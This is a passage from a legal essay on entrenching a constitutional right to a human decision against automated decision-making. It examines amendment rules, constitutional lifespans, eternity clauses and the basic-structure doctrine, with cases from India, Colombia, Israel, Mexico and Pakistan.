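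Entrenching the right also risks entrenching a mistake. Huq fears that a right to a human decision could delay better machines, and Verfassungsblog (2025) warns that trust in human oversight may preserve flawed practices merely because they are human. Legal wording also becomes outdated, as the long trouble over "solely" shows. Even Shany recommends a non-binding instrument for now, partly because he wants elected bodies to help write any binding one.

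Leaving the matter to ordinary politics can also close off choices. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, examines courts that combine human judges with AI. Judges normally adapt legal rules gradually as social norms change. She argues that programmers give a rule a new kind of permanence when they translate it into software, because changing the rule then means changing the system too. The law may therefore stagnate even though no one voted to entrench it.

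The same thing can happen to the workforce. If a state automates a decision, as Arkansas did with home-care hours, and then dismisses the people who know how to make it, a later legislature can restore the right quickly but will still need years to recruit and train replacements. A majority that automates today therefore binds its successors to some extent, as Posner and Vermeule say a majority does when it borrows. This weakens the claim that ordinary legislation always leaves later legislatures free to choose. Still, a determined government with enough money can rebuild an office, whereas no amount of money lets a minority in parliament repeal an entrenched clause.

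### A diagnostic system better than any doctor

Under the sample clause, a diagnostic system more accurate than any doctor in the country could diagnose patients and approve their treatment with no doctor present. The clause would matter only when someone stood to lose something, such as when a public health service refused treatment, a hospital detained a psychiatric patient, or a pilot lost her licence on medical grounds.

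Suppose the system refuses an expensive treatment to 1,000 patients and is wrong about 20 of them. The clause requires a doctor to decide each case. If she corrects 10 of those errors but also overrules 30 correct refusals, the number of errors rises from 20 to 40. If she always agrees with the system, the number stays at 20 and her review has no effect. She reduces errors only if she is right in more than half the cases in which she overrules the system.

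Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad, which they often aren't. With the doctor, 10 patients instead of 20 wrongly go without treatment, and 30 receive treatment that won't help them. A rich country might accept that for a harmless drug, but it would be hard to defend for donated livers, because a liver given to the wrong patient can't go to someone it would help.

The clause also lets a doctor refuse treatment that the better system recommends, since she is an identified human being who considered the case. An ordinary statute could fill this gap by forbidding doctors to refuse what the system would grant. Doctors could still approve treatment that the system would deny, so the statute would be compatible with the clause. Lobel's stronger rule would conflict with the clause because it would bar doctors from overruling the system at all.

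The refusal argument is weak here if the question is purely medical, because whether a patient has cancer doesn't depend on what the government wants. But whether a patient of 85 should receive the treatment, or whether a diagnosis justifies locking someone up, does depend on policy. A sensible reading of the clause would let the doctor accept the machine's diagnosis as a fact and require her to decide what follows from it. This would preserve most of the gain in accuracy, provided officials didn't present policy choices as part of the diagnosis.

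### Narrower clauses and renewal

Drafters could entrench the right only for decisions to coerce, such as imprisonment, detention and the use of force, and leave benefits and dismissals to ordinary statute. The refusal argument and Holmes's point about elections are both strongest for coercion. Huq's doubts about machines also apply most clearly there, because criminal courts assign blame and make moral judgments. Legislatures could still experiment with machines that process benefits, and repeal any laws that didn't work.

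The narrower clause would not help Straub. It also rests on the assumption that withdrawing someone's income is less severe than locking them up. If machines did most of the work, many more people might live on public payments, and a government could punish a critic by stopping those payments. A coercion clause written for that world would have to cover the loss of whatever income a person lives on, which would restore much of the original text.

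Another option is to make the right temporary. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, so that no generation ruled the next. But if the sample clause lapsed unless parliament renewed it, opponents could end the right just by blocking the renewal vote. New York has a safer default. Every twenty years, its voters decide whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution, and if they vote no, the existing text stays in force. Similarly, repealing the sample clause could require a supermajority in most years, but only a simple majority in a referendum held every ten or twenty years.

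Drafters could also put the time limit on exceptions to the right. Under part of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, a legislature may declare that a law applies despite certain rights, but the declaration expires after five years unless the legislature renews it. Under a similar rule, parliament could let a machine make a particular type of decision for five years once an independent test showed that it outperformed the officials. The diagnostic system might qualify, but it should be harder for a system that detains protesters to do so, because no test could show that the detentions were justified.

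Renewal could still become routine, and after five years there might be few trained people left to take the decisions back. The law would have to require the state to keep some people practised in making them. Fixed dates have another drawback if machines replace workers and soldiers, because the population might have much less power over its government at the time of the vote than when the clause was adopted.

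## Whether provisions that are hard to amend last longer

Supporters and opponents of entrenching a right both assume that a clause needing a two-thirds vote to amend will outlast one needing a bare majority. Whether entrenchment works depends partly on whether it is meant to preserve the provision or the whole constitution, because either can outlast the other. The US constitution is hard to amend and still in force, but its ban on alcohol, ratified in January 1919, was repealed in December 1933. Several articles on religion in Germany's Weimar constitution outlived it because the Basic Law incorporated them in 1949.

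A provision can stay in a constitution without being obeyed. Since 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment has forbidden American states to deny anyone the vote because of race, yet southern states kept most Black citizens from voting for much of the following century. Statistical studies of amendment rules mostly measure whether the text changes, not whether governments obey it.

### Measuring how hard a constitution is to amend

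*Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (Lutz, 1994) examined all amendments in the fifty American states since 1776 and checked the patterns against 32 national constitutions. Lutz broke each amendment procedure into steps, such as a legislative vote or a referendum, scored the difficulty of each step and added up the scores. On his index, the US constitution was the second hardest to amend, after that of the former Yugoslavia.

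A later approach counts veto players, the people or institutions that must agree before an amendment can pass. Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, adds up the majorities that each of them requires. Greece needs three-fifths of one parliament and half of another, so it scores 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10. Germany needs two-thirds in both chambers, but the second adds only a little difficulty because much the same parties sit in both. Tsebelis measures how far the parties' shares differ between the chambers (0.281 for Germany), multiplies two-thirds by 1.281 to get about 0.854, and adds 0.01 for a minor complication, which gives Germany a score of 0.864. Scores for 94 democracies ranged from 0.5 to 1.51, averaging 0.88.

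Greece scores higher than Germany largely because of its intervening election. But *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (Contiades and Fotiadou, 2016) says that this election hardly influences opinion on the amendment, because Greeks vote on the parties' general programmes. The election slows the process without giving voters much of a say, which an index based on the written rules can't measure.

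The indexes also disagree with one another. In a later chapter by Tsebelis, *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, his index has a correlation of 0.78 with one rival and 0.09 with another, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. His index gives each constitution a single score and leaves out special procedures for particular articles, so it would not count a rule like South Africa's 75 per cent requirement for its founding values, which is the kind of rule supporters of the sample clause would probably want.

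### How long constitutions last

*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) found that only half of constitutions last more than 19 years. The abstract of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) gives a mean of 17 years across all countries since 1789. Lifespans vary widely by region, and the mean in western Europe was about 77 years between 1789 and 2001. The 2007 paper identified ambitious executives as a principal threat to constitutions, and wars and other crises as shocks that destabilise them.

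The same research found that an inclusive adoption process, specific wording, and a flexible amendment procedure help a constitution survive. The finding on flexibility poses a problem for anyone who hopes to protect a right by making the constitution hard to amend.

Norway shows how being easy to amend can help a constitution last. Its 1814 constitution originally barred Jews from the kingdom, but parliament removed the ban by amendment in 1851, so opponents did not need a new constitution. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton credit this ease of change for the document's long life, and count only 14 of 900 national constitutions that have reached the age of 100.

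Yet Norway's constitution is not especially easy to amend, since an amendment needs two-thirds of parliament after an intervening election. "Flexible" here means that a broad coalition can change the constitution, not that any government can. This moderate flexibility avoids two problems. People with a serious grievance have a reason to replace or ignore a constitution that even a broad coalition can't change, while the opposition has less reason to defend one that gives it little protection because any government can change it.

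A strict amendment rule makes the sample clause harder to delete, but if it also makes the constitution more likely to collapse, the clause may still disappear. The drafters of a new constitution can leave it out without meeting the old two-thirds requirement.

### The dispute over whether the amendment rule matters

Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, questioned whether strict amendment rules reduce amendments. They analysed 790 current and former constitutions and found that the amendment procedure had no statistically significant effect on how often countries amended them. A better predictor was "amendment culture", their term for shared attitudes about whether amending the constitution is desirable, regardless of the particular proposal.

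Britain fits this explanation. Parliament can change any part of the constitution by a simple majority, but the legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones dates the present settlement to 1689, which makes it older than any other on his list. Contiades and Fotiadou attribute much of the British system's stability to politicians' self-restraint.

Ginsburg and Melton measured attitudes indirectly, by the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution. For the United States, that was the Articles of Confederation, which, as *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes, Americans never amended. But the Articles required all thirteen states to agree to any amendment, so the absence of amendments may be due more to that rule than to American attitudes. This problem also affects other countries, because nations often keep the same amendment rule when they replace a constitution.

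*What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* measures culture more directly, using indices of national culture for up to 128 constitutional periods in 54 countries. It finds more frequent amendments in individualistic cultures and in those more comfortable with uncertainty. So culture may well matter, even if the previous amendment rate is a poor measure of it.

Tsebelis replies that the rule matters too, at least in democracies. He excludes dictatorships because their governments may not follow the constitution at all. In his 94 democracies, an increase of one standard deviation in rigidity (0.27 on his scale) goes with a fall of a third of a standard deviation in the frequency of amendments. This relationship is unlikely to be chance, but it is modest, as rigidity accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation between countries (the square of the coefficient, 0.335).

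His later chapter, which covers 103 democracies, gives a rough estimate of how much a referendum requirement might reduce the frequency of amendments. The requirement adds 0.5 to a country's rigidity score. Under the fitted equation, a country of average rigidity amends its constitution in about one year out of four, while the same country with a referendum requirement does so in about one year out of nine. For amendments that experts rated as fundamental, the interval grows from roughly 26 years to 97. The margin of error on this last estimate is wide, and the true effect could be much smaller.

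Tsebelis also explains why the evidence looks untidy. Strict rules make amendments rare everywhere. Loose rules only permit them, so some countries with loose rules amend constantly, while others hardly ever do because their politicians are content with the existing text. A study that tests only for a straight-line relationship can miss this pattern.

Other researchers are split. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* lists six works that found that rigid rules reduce amendments and four that found no effect. I find Tsebelis more convincing on democracies, but his reason for excluding dictatorships limits how much his result helps supporters of the sample clause. The result suggests that strict rules slow down governments that already follow their constitutions, but it gives no reason to expect the same of a government that doesn't.

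Even within democracies, it is hard to show that strict amendment rules make provisions last longer, because countries choose their own rules. A divided society may adopt a strict rule because its parties distrust each other, and that distrust would block most amendments under any rule. Counting failed attempts is also a poor way to measure a rule's effect. Members of the US Congress have proposed about 12,000 amendments, of which 27 succeeded, but many sponsors never expected theirs to pass. The count also omits amendments that the rule deterred, since a government that knows it lacks the votes may propose nothing.

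Countries tend to change their amendment rules when their politics is changing too, which makes the effect of the rule hard to isolate. Counts of amendments per year also don't measure how long a single clause survives, because they include amendments that add rights, remove them or do neither. A rule that delays the repeal of the sample clause will normally delay its adoption too.

### Frequent amendment as a way to control officials

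Most democratic constitutions today change often. California's voters, for example, have amended their state constitution more than 500 times. Versteeg and Zackin (2016), in *Constitutions Unentrenched*, draw on national and American state constitutions to argue that frequent amendment can be a deliberate way of controlling those in power. Drafters wrote very specific instructions and updated them as circumstances changed, which left judges and officials less discretion than a broad, entrenched principle would have.

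Suppose a court decides that an official has "considered the case" under the sample clause if she looked at the machine's result for ten seconds. If the constitution is easy to amend, supporters of the right could add a sentence requiring the official to read the person's file and write down her reasons, but if it is hard to amend, they would probably have to wait for the judges to change their minds.

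Frequent amendment protects a right to a human decision against judges and officials who interpret it so narrowly that it has little effect, provided its supporters can keep winning votes. But opponents could use the same procedure to add a sentence exempting decisions about benefits. Frequent amendment therefore offers little protection against a hostile majority, which is the threat most people want entrenchment to guard against.

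### An illustrative survival calculation

Even a small risk of repeal adds up over a century. Suppose, for illustration, that in each four-year term opponents of the sample clause have a 5 per cent chance of winning the required supermajority and repealing it. If each term's risk is independent, the clause has about a 28 per cent chance of surviving 25 terms (0.95²⁵). If a stricter rule reduces the risk to 1 per cent per term, that chance rises to about 78 per cent.

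| Risk of repeal in each term | Chance of surviving 100 years | Time until the chance of survival falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 28 per cent | about 54 years |
| 1 per cent | 78 per cent | about 276 years |

These numbers show a large benefit from a stricter rule, but they leave out the risk that the whole constitution is replaced. If half of all constitutions fail within 19 years and the risk stays constant, fewer than 3 per cent last 100 years. In a country with that average risk, where each new constitution drops the clause, cutting the risk of repeal from 5 to 1 per cent raises the clause's chance of lasting a century only from about 0.7 to 2 per cent. A stricter rule therefore helps most in countries whose constitutions are already stable.

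The assumption of independence is a more serious problem, because a party that wins a supermajority once is often strong at the next election too. By itself, this may mean that 28 per cent is too pessimistic, since supermajorities that come in runs put the clause at risk on fewer separate occasions than the same number spread out.

The odds change if power shifts permanently. Suppose the risk of repeal is 1 per cent per term for twelve four-year terms, then rises to 50 per cent because one group gains lasting control of the state. The clause has an 89 per cent chance of surviving the first 48 years but, if it does, only a 3 per cent chance of lasting another 20. Someone who had studied the elections of those 48 years could not have predicted the rise in risk.

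Rulers who no longer needed the population's cooperation might gain such a hold. If they did, even a careful estimate based on past elections would put the risk of repeal far too low.

### Clauses that no majority may amend

An unamendable clause seems to eliminate the risk of lawful repeal. Yaniv Roznai examined 742 constitutions for *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017) and found unamendable clauses in 212 of them, more than a quarter. About 17 per cent of the constitutions adopted before 1945 had such a clause, compared with more than half of those adopted between 1989 and 2013.

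The best-known example is Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law. It forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' participation in legislation, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. The rest of the Basic Law is fairly flexible. A broad coalition can change it, and parliament has amended it more than 60 times.

Even this protection has limits. Article 79(3) is not on its own list of things parliament may not amend, although German lawyers generally assume that parliament can't simply delete it. Under Article 146, the Basic Law will cease to apply when the German people freely adopt a new constitution. If Germany added the sample clause as an ordinary article, Article 79(3) would protect it only if judges treated a human decision as part of human dignity.

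Germany's Basic Law has lasted since 1949, but this is weak evidence that its eternity clause works, because no government since then has tried to abolish democracy by amendment.

By February 1861, seven southern states had seceded from the United States. To win them back and keep others from following, Congress proposed the Corwin Amendment, which would have forbidden any later amendment that gave Congress the power to abolish slavery within a state. The House passed it by 133 votes to 65 and the Senate by 24 to 12, exactly the two-thirds required. Abraham Lincoln said in his inaugural address that he had no objection to making this protection for slavery "express and irrevocable".

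The seceded states did not return, and war began in April. A handful of states ratified the Corwin Amendment, far short of the three-quarters it needed. In December 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery.

The Corwin Amendment never took effect, so nobody can know how well it would have held. It restricted only amendments that gave Congress a power, so a later amendment could have abolished slavery directly. More importantly, its promise of permanence did not settle a conflict in which the two sides no longer trusted each other. Drafters still use eternity clauses to protect settlements after wars and dictatorships. *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making* (Suteu, 2017) examines both their limits and their promise.

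An earlier, temporary American protection for slavery lasted its full term. The original constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808 and barred amendments to that provision until then. Congress's ban took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day allowed. However, the states that wanted the protection had considerable power in Congress throughout, so the clause may have had little effect on how long it lasted.

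### Where to put the sample clause

These findings are a reason not to make a whole constitution rigid to protect one right. Dixon and Landau, in *Tiered Constitutional Design*, contrast short, abstract, rigid constitutions with long, detailed, flexible ones. A tiered constitution combines the two by setting different amendment rules for different provisions. Amending the sample clause could require two-thirds of parliament and a referendum, while most of the constitution remained easier to change. People with unrelated grievances would then have less reason to replace the whole document.

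The clause is short and abstract, so it would also need detail, such as how many cases one official may decide in a day. That detail could go in a lower tier, where a smaller majority could update it as technology changed. But a government that couldn't repeal the clause might use the lower tier to weaken it, for example by setting the daily limit at 5,000 cases. Britain has a similar risk, because a minister may define "meaningful human involvement" by regulation. The upper tier should therefore require a minimum, such as enough time for the official to read the file, and state that nothing in the lower tier may reduce it.

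The clause should require a referendum for adoption as well as repeal. McGinnis and Rappaport's argument for symmetry supports this, as does the finding that inclusive adoption helps constitutions last. A referendum on adoption makes failure more likely, as supporters of a similar right in Zurich discovered, but winning one would show that the clause has support outside parliament.

I would not make the clause unamendable. The risk of entrenching a mistake is greater when no majority can correct it, and opponents with enough support to amend the clause might instead replace the constitution. An unamendable clause would be easier to justify if the right covered only coercion, such as imprisonment.

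## Courts that strike down constitutional amendments

India's constitution has no eternity clause, but since 1973 its Supreme Court has claimed the power to strike down correctly passed amendments that destroy something fundamental. If judges considered the right to a human decision fundamental, they could protect the sample clause from repeal even though its drafters didn't write that protection into it.

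### The argument from delegated power

The reasoning starts from an old French distinction between making a constitution and amending one, which Yaniv Roznai develops in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*. The people make the constitution, using what he calls primary constituent power. The constitution then authorises some body, usually parliament, to amend it. This amending power is secondary because parliament holds it only as a delegate under the constitution. A delegate may not destroy the source of its authority, just as a tenant whose lease allows alterations may not demolish the house. An amendment that did so would be void even if every member of parliament had voted for it.

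Roznai thinks the power to amend a constitution is limited because it is delegated, even if the constitution places no express limit on amendments. An eternity clause, which bars certain amendments, can add further limits.

An obvious objection to this doctrine is that it lets unelected judges decide what is fundamental. When a court wrongly strikes down a statute, parliament can correct the mistake by amending the constitution. It can't correct a wrongly struck-down amendment this way, because the court may strike down the new amendment too. The court may also be ruling on its own power, as India's Supreme Court did in 2015 when it voided, by four votes to one, an amendment that would have given the law minister and other non-judges a say in choosing judges. Senior judges had controlled those appointments before the amendment.

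Defenders reply that judges have the final say only over parliament. *Amendment Power, Constituent Power, and Popular Sovereignty* (Roznai 2017) describes the people's power to make a constitution as unlimited, so they can always adopt a new one. But replacing a whole constitution is a drastic way to change one rule, and few constitutions provide a procedure for doing so.

The theory of constituent power also requires somebody to speak for the people. Doyle (2019), in *Populist constitutionalism and constituent power*, objects that the theory treats the people as a single entity that persists through time, which supports populists who claim to act for it. In January 1999, Venezuela's Supreme Court allowed a referendum on a constituent assembly that the existing constitution did not provide for. Hugo Chávez's supporters won more than 90 per cent of the assembly's seats, and it soon stripped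 the elected Congress of most of its powers.

Roznai's chapter partly answers the objection about judges by linking the strictness of review to the amendment procedure. In his view, courts should defer more to an amendment that followed wide public participation, and less to one that a government passed with its ordinary majority.

### India, Colombia, Kenya and Israel

Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, challenged land reforms that threatened its property. On 24 April 1973, thirteen judges of India's Supreme Court ruled seven to six that Parliament could amend any article of the constitution but could not alter its "basic structure". The judges in the majority listed different features of this structure, including democratic government and the separation of powers. The court upheld most of the amendments in dispute.

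Indira Gandhi's government responded in 1976 with an amendment declaring that no court could question a constitutional amendment and that Parliament's amending power had no limits. In *Minerva Mills* (1980), all five judges struck down these provisions. They reasoned that Parliament could not use a limited power to give itself an unlimited one. (They split four to one over another part of the amendment, which shielded a wide class of laws from challenges based on certain rights.) The judgment had much the same effect as double entrenchment, although the constitution's text did not provide for it.

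Indian governments could also avoid some court challenges by amending the constitution to add laws to its Ninth Schedule, a list of laws protected from challenges based on fundamental rights. In 2007 Chief Justice Sabharwal, writing for nine judges, held that laws added to the list after the *Kesavananda* judgment must respect the basic structure. An Indian government therefore couldn't shield a law on machine sentencing from review merely by adding it to the list.

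Colombia's Constitutional Court has held since 2003 that Congress's power to "reform" the constitution does not include substituting a different one. The judges identify an essential element of the constitution and ask whether the amendment replaces it with something incompatible. In 2005 they allowed President Álvaro Uribe to seek a second consecutive term, but in February 2010 they voted seven to two against a referendum on allowing a third. They found that the process had seriously violated procedure and that a third term would upset the balance between the president and the institutions meant to check him. Uribe accepted the ruling and left office that August.

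Kenya's Supreme Court rejected the basic-structure doctrine but blocked a package of amendments on procedural grounds. President Uhuru Kenyatta's Building Bridges Initiative had proposed 74 changes, including a new post of prime minister. Two lower courts blocked it, partly on basic-structure grounds. On 31 March 2022 the Supreme Court held by six to one that the doctrine does not apply in Kenya, whose constitution already requires a referendum to change its most important parts. But a majority held that a president may not use the amendment procedure reserved for citizens, as Kenyatta had done.

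Israel has no single written constitution but has Basic Laws, which the Knesset, its parliament, can pass by an ordinary majority, as Monash Lens' *Israel’s Supreme Court ruling* explains. In July 2023, 64 of the Knesset's 120 members voted for an amendment to stop courts from overturning ministers' decisions as unreasonable, according to Globes' *High Court strikes down reasonableness amendment*. The Supreme Court struck down the amendment by eight to seven on 1 January 2024.

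Many more than the eight justices in the majority agreed that the court could review Basic Laws at all. PBS's *Israel's Supreme Court overturns part of Netanyahu's controversial judicial overhaul* reports 12 of the fifteen, while IRAC's *In a Historic Decision for Israeli Democracy* reports 13. Roznai's sliding scale supports strict review here, since the government needed no more votes than for an ordinary statute. But the result was fragile, as two justices in the majority had already retired and could take part only because Israeli law gives retired judges three months to finish their cases.

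### Courts that removed presidential term limits

Judges in Honduras and Bolivia helped presidents stay in power by using the idea that constitutional text can be void. They set aside provisions of the original constitution. Roznai's theory does not justify this, because the makers of a constitution are not parliament's delegates.

The Honduran constitution limited presidents to one term and forbade amending that limit. In 2012 Congress dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. In April 2015 the chamber declared the limit inapplicable, ruling that it violated rights such as free expression. President Juan Orlando Hernández then won a second term in the disputed 2017 election.

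In February 2016, 51 per cent of Bolivian voters voted against letting President Evo Morales run again. In November 2017, the constitutional tribunal ruled that he could run anyway because term limits violated a human right to take part in politics. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2021 that there is no right to indefinite re-election, and the Bolivian tribunal changed its position in 2023.

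A loyal court could use the same method against the sample clause. It might hold that human judges violate the more fundamental right to equal treatment because they sentence similar offenders differently. The court could draw much of its argument from Huq's proposed right to "a well-calibrated machine decision," though he did not design it for that purpose.

### Mexico since the bar on review

In September 2024 Mexico amended its constitution to make federal judges stand for popular election. A federal judge ordered President Claudia Sheinbaum to remove the reform from the official gazette, and she refused. At the end of October, Congress and the states adopted another amendment, which barred courts from reviewing constitutional amendments and applied to pending cases.

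On 5 November the Supreme Court considered a proposal to annul part of the judicial reform. Seven of the eleven justices supported it, but annulment required eight votes. In June 2025 voters elected a new court of nine justices, three of whom had sat on the old one. Turnout was about 13 per cent.

On 28 May 2026 the new court overturned a ruling that had granted an *amparo*, a court order protecting someone's rights, against the judicial reform that created the court. Infobae's *Suprema Corte se protege a sí misma y descarta amparo* (2026) reports that the justices dismissed the case because the constitution does not allow such challenges. India's judges had struck down a similar bar in *Minerva Mills*.

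The bar also affects the enforcement of voting rules. The opposition party PRI alleged irregularities in how Congress approved a June 2026 amendment on foreign interference in elections. The justices unanimously rejected the challenge because the constitution forbids such challenges to amendments, according to Excélsior's *Corte rechazó reclamo del PRI contra reforma para anular elecciones*. If this reasoning covers every procedural fault, a government could repeal a clause like the sample one without the required two-thirds vote, and opponents would struggle to find a court that could rule on the violation.

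Lawyers have looked for ways around the bar on challenging amendments. Another amendment of June 2026 would let sitting electoral judges seek a further term in 2028, although Article 99 still limits them to six years that cannot be extended. La Razón's *Piden a la SCJN definir si magistrados electorales pueden reelegirse en 2028* (2026) reported that two organisations asked the Supreme Court which provision prevails and stressed that they were not challenging the amendment. In August 2026 a lower judge granted an amparo against the judicial reform, but El Imparcial's *Juez concede el primer amparo contra la reforma judicial de 2024* (2026) notes that it protects only three people and that higher judges may revoke it.

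Vanguardia's *Acusan retrocesos con reforma judicial* (2026) reports that an association of federal judges complained the same month that the new court systematically favours the government. The association is not neutral, since it opposed the reform and many of its members stood to lose their posts. The court also receives few important cases. El Imparcial's *Menos reformas federales llegan a la Suprema Corte* (2026) reports that opponents challenged only three federal laws there in 2025 and 2026, and that specialists link the decline to the dominance of the governing party, Morena, and its allies in Congress. A group of legislators needs a third of the seats in a chamber to bring this type of challenge.

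### Pakistan's new constitutional court

Since 1985, Pakistan's constitution has forbidden courts to question amendments. But in 2015, most of the seventeen judges hearing a challenge to military courts accepted that Parliament could not destroy the constitution's "salient features". The full bench still upheld the military courts by eleven votes to six.

In October 2024 Pakistan's Parliament passed the 26th Amendment, which moved constitutional cases to special benches within the Supreme Court. It also gave non-judges a majority on the commission that picks judges for those benches. A year later, one of the benches was hearing 37 petitions against the amendment that had created it, according to Pakistan Today's *‘Challenges to 26th Amend’* (2025).

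About three weeks after that hearing, on 13 November 2025, Parliament passed the 27th Amendment, which gave constitutional cases to a new Federal Constitutional Court. The president appointed its chief justice and first judges on the prime minister's advice, under rules described in the International Commission of Jurists' *Pakistan* (2025). Dawn's *27th Amendment* points out that the court is not bound by earlier Supreme Court decisions, so it may ignore the 2015 ruling on salient features. Two senior Supreme Court judges resigned on the day the amendment became law.

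Within two weeks, a lawyer had asked the new court to strike down the amendment that created it, according to Dawn's *Federal Constitutional Court moved against law that created it*. In August 2026 a retired judge petitioned the Supreme Court instead, arguing that Parliament could not change the constitution's basic features. The registrar refused to accept the petition and said that such cases belong in the Federal Constitutional Court (Express News, 2026), so the only judges who may hear the challenge would have to abolish their own court to grant it.

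The new court decided 8,735 cases in its first year, according to the state broadcaster, Radio Pakistan (*Federal Constitutional Court completes first year, decides 8,735 cases*, 2026). Its relationship with the Supreme Court remains unsettled. The Supreme Court called the two "coordinate courts", neither subordinate to the other (Geo News, *SC, FCC have distinct jurisdictions, neither is subordinate, rules Supreme Court*). But in a later judgment, the new court claimed that even its incidental remarks on the law bind the Supreme Court (Malik, *FCC says its legal observations binding on Supreme Court*, 2026).

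The government says it wanted to curb judicial overreach, reduce the backlog of cases and give Parliament a role in judicial appointments. The complaint about overreach has some basis, and even the International Commission of Jurists, a human-rights organisation, agrees that the Supreme Court had encroached on Parliament's role (Pakistan Link, 2026). But in November 2026 the organisation concluded that the two amendments had resulted in "judicial capture" (*New report finds effective "judicial capture" in Pakistan*, 2026). That month Bilawal Bhutto Zardari, whose party had helped to pass the 27th Amendment, said it had gone through by "brute majority". *Bilawal's speech raises more questions about FCC* (Malik, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thinks repairing the damage would take decades even after a repeal.

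### Applying the doctrine to the sample clause

Suppose a country adds the sample clause to its constitution by amendment, and a later government wins the votes to repeal it. Supporters of the clause ask a court to strike down the repeal. Their first difficulty is that the constitution worked for years without the clause, so repealing it would seem to restore the old constitution rather than destroy it.

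They could answer that the clause only spelled out something the constitution had always required. India's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1994, when it treated secularism as a basic feature of the constitution from the start, even though Parliament had only added the word "secular" to the preamble in 1976.

Another difficulty is that the clause covers so many kinds of decision. A court might well find that imposing a prison sentence without a human judge destroys the independence of the judiciary or the right to a fair trial, but it would be much less likely to find that letting software set Nicholas Bessey's care budget destroys the constitution.

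A government could also avoid a clear confrontation with the courts by acting gradually. Under Colombia's test, an amendment that required machines to try all criminal cases would probably replace an essential element of the constitution. Repealing the sample clause would not itself require any automation. If the government repealed the clause first and then automated one type of case at a time by statute, judges might never face a single measure drastic enough to strike down.

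### Whether "judge", "vote" and "trial" presuppose people

A stronger argument, independent of the sample clause, would be that the institutions the basic structure protects cannot exist without human judgment. Constitutions require judges to take an oath, retire at a certain age and leave office for misconduct, and these rules make sense only for people. Constitutions also give the vote to citizens above a certain age, and a trial has traditionally meant that an accused person answers to other people who could acquit. On this view, an amendment that removed human judgment would abolish these institutions even if it kept their names.

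Courts have reasoned this way about statutes. The UK Supreme Court held in 2023 that an "inventor" under patent law must be a person. In 2025 an American federal appeals court held that an "author" under the Copyright Act must be human, partly because the act ties copyright to the author's lifespan and mentions the author's heirs.

However, showing what a word means in an existing law does not show that nobody may change it. Parliament could amend the constitution to say that "judge" includes an approved automated system, and exempt such systems from the retirement age. Drafters also assume many things without making them essential. The drafters of eighteenth-century constitutions assumed that judges would be men, but hardly anyone now thinks that admitting women destroyed the courts. Opponents of the basic-structure argument can add that a fair trial exists to reach correct and impartial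 decisions, and that a machine might do this better.

The argument is most convincing for voting. If software predicted what citizens wanted and cast their votes for them, the people would no longer govern themselves, even if the predictions were accurate. Judging is different, because citizens could choose machine judges in a free election and remove them in the next. A court would need a reason beyond wording to treat human judges as part of the basic structure. It might argue that a judge must be able to refuse the government, which a machine under the government's control could not reliably do. But this would support a ban on government control of judging machines at least as directly as a requirement for human judges.

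No court appears to have held that human judgment belongs to the unamendable core of a constitution, but Colombia's Constitutional Court has come fairly close. In 2024 it reviewed a decision about an autistic child's medical costs that a judge had written while consulting ChatGPT. The court let the decision stand because the judge had reached his conclusion himself, but it said that AI must not replace human reasoning in judging. The ruling concerned the right to due process. If Congress tried to authorise machine judges by amendment, the court could combine this ruling with the substitution doctrine to strike down the amendment, though the ruling doesn't require it to.

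### Independent judges and obedient officials

Even in India, the doctrine was nearly overturned. The day after the *Kesavananda* judgment, Gandhi's government passed over three judges from the majority and chose A. N. Ray, who had dissented, as the next chief justice. In November 1975 Ray assembled thirteen judges to reconsider the ruling, then dissolved the bench after two days of argument. If seven judges had voted to overturn it, Parliament's amending power might have become unlimited without any new amendment. A government that packs a court, as Hungary's did after 2010, can obtain such votes.

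Even independent judges depend on officials to carry out their rulings. Uribe left office after Colombia's court ruled against a third term, but in Mexico Sheinbaum refused a judge's order to remove the judicial reform from the official gazette. If a court struck down an amendment that had introduced machine sentencing, someone would have to shut down the system and release or retry the people it had sentenced. In a prison run by machines, the ruling would take effect only if whoever controlled the machines obeyed it.

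## How constitutional hardball defeats entrenchment by lawful means

Governments have removed entrenched protections while obeying every rule in force, rather than visibly breaking the law by ignoring a court order. Tushnet (2004) named this kind of politics in *Constitutional Hardball*. A move counts as hardball if lawyers can at least barely defend it under existing doctrine, if it breaks an understanding that politicians had treated as settled, and if control of the national government is at stake. Tushnet notes that these understandings are hard to identify outside a crisis because they go without saying.

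In 1987 the US Senate held hearings on Robert Bork, President Reagan's nominee to the Supreme Court, and voted him down, which was ordinary hard politics. In 2016 the Republican majority refused for months to hold a hearing on Merrick Garland, President Obama's nominee, leaving the seat for the next president to fill. The refusal was defensible because the constitution sets no deadline for considering a nominee, but Fishkin and Pozen (2018), in *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball*, call the blockade "arguably unprecedented".

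Two related ideas differ from constitutional hardball. David Landau's *Abusive Constitutionalism* (2013) is about governments that amend or replace a constitution to make the country significantly less democratic. Kim Lane Scheppele's *Autocratic Legalism* (2018) describes elected leaders who use their mandates to pass one lawful reform after another until no institution can check them. The Senate's treatment of Garland was hardball but fits neither description, because the Senate changed no law and obstructed the sitting president.

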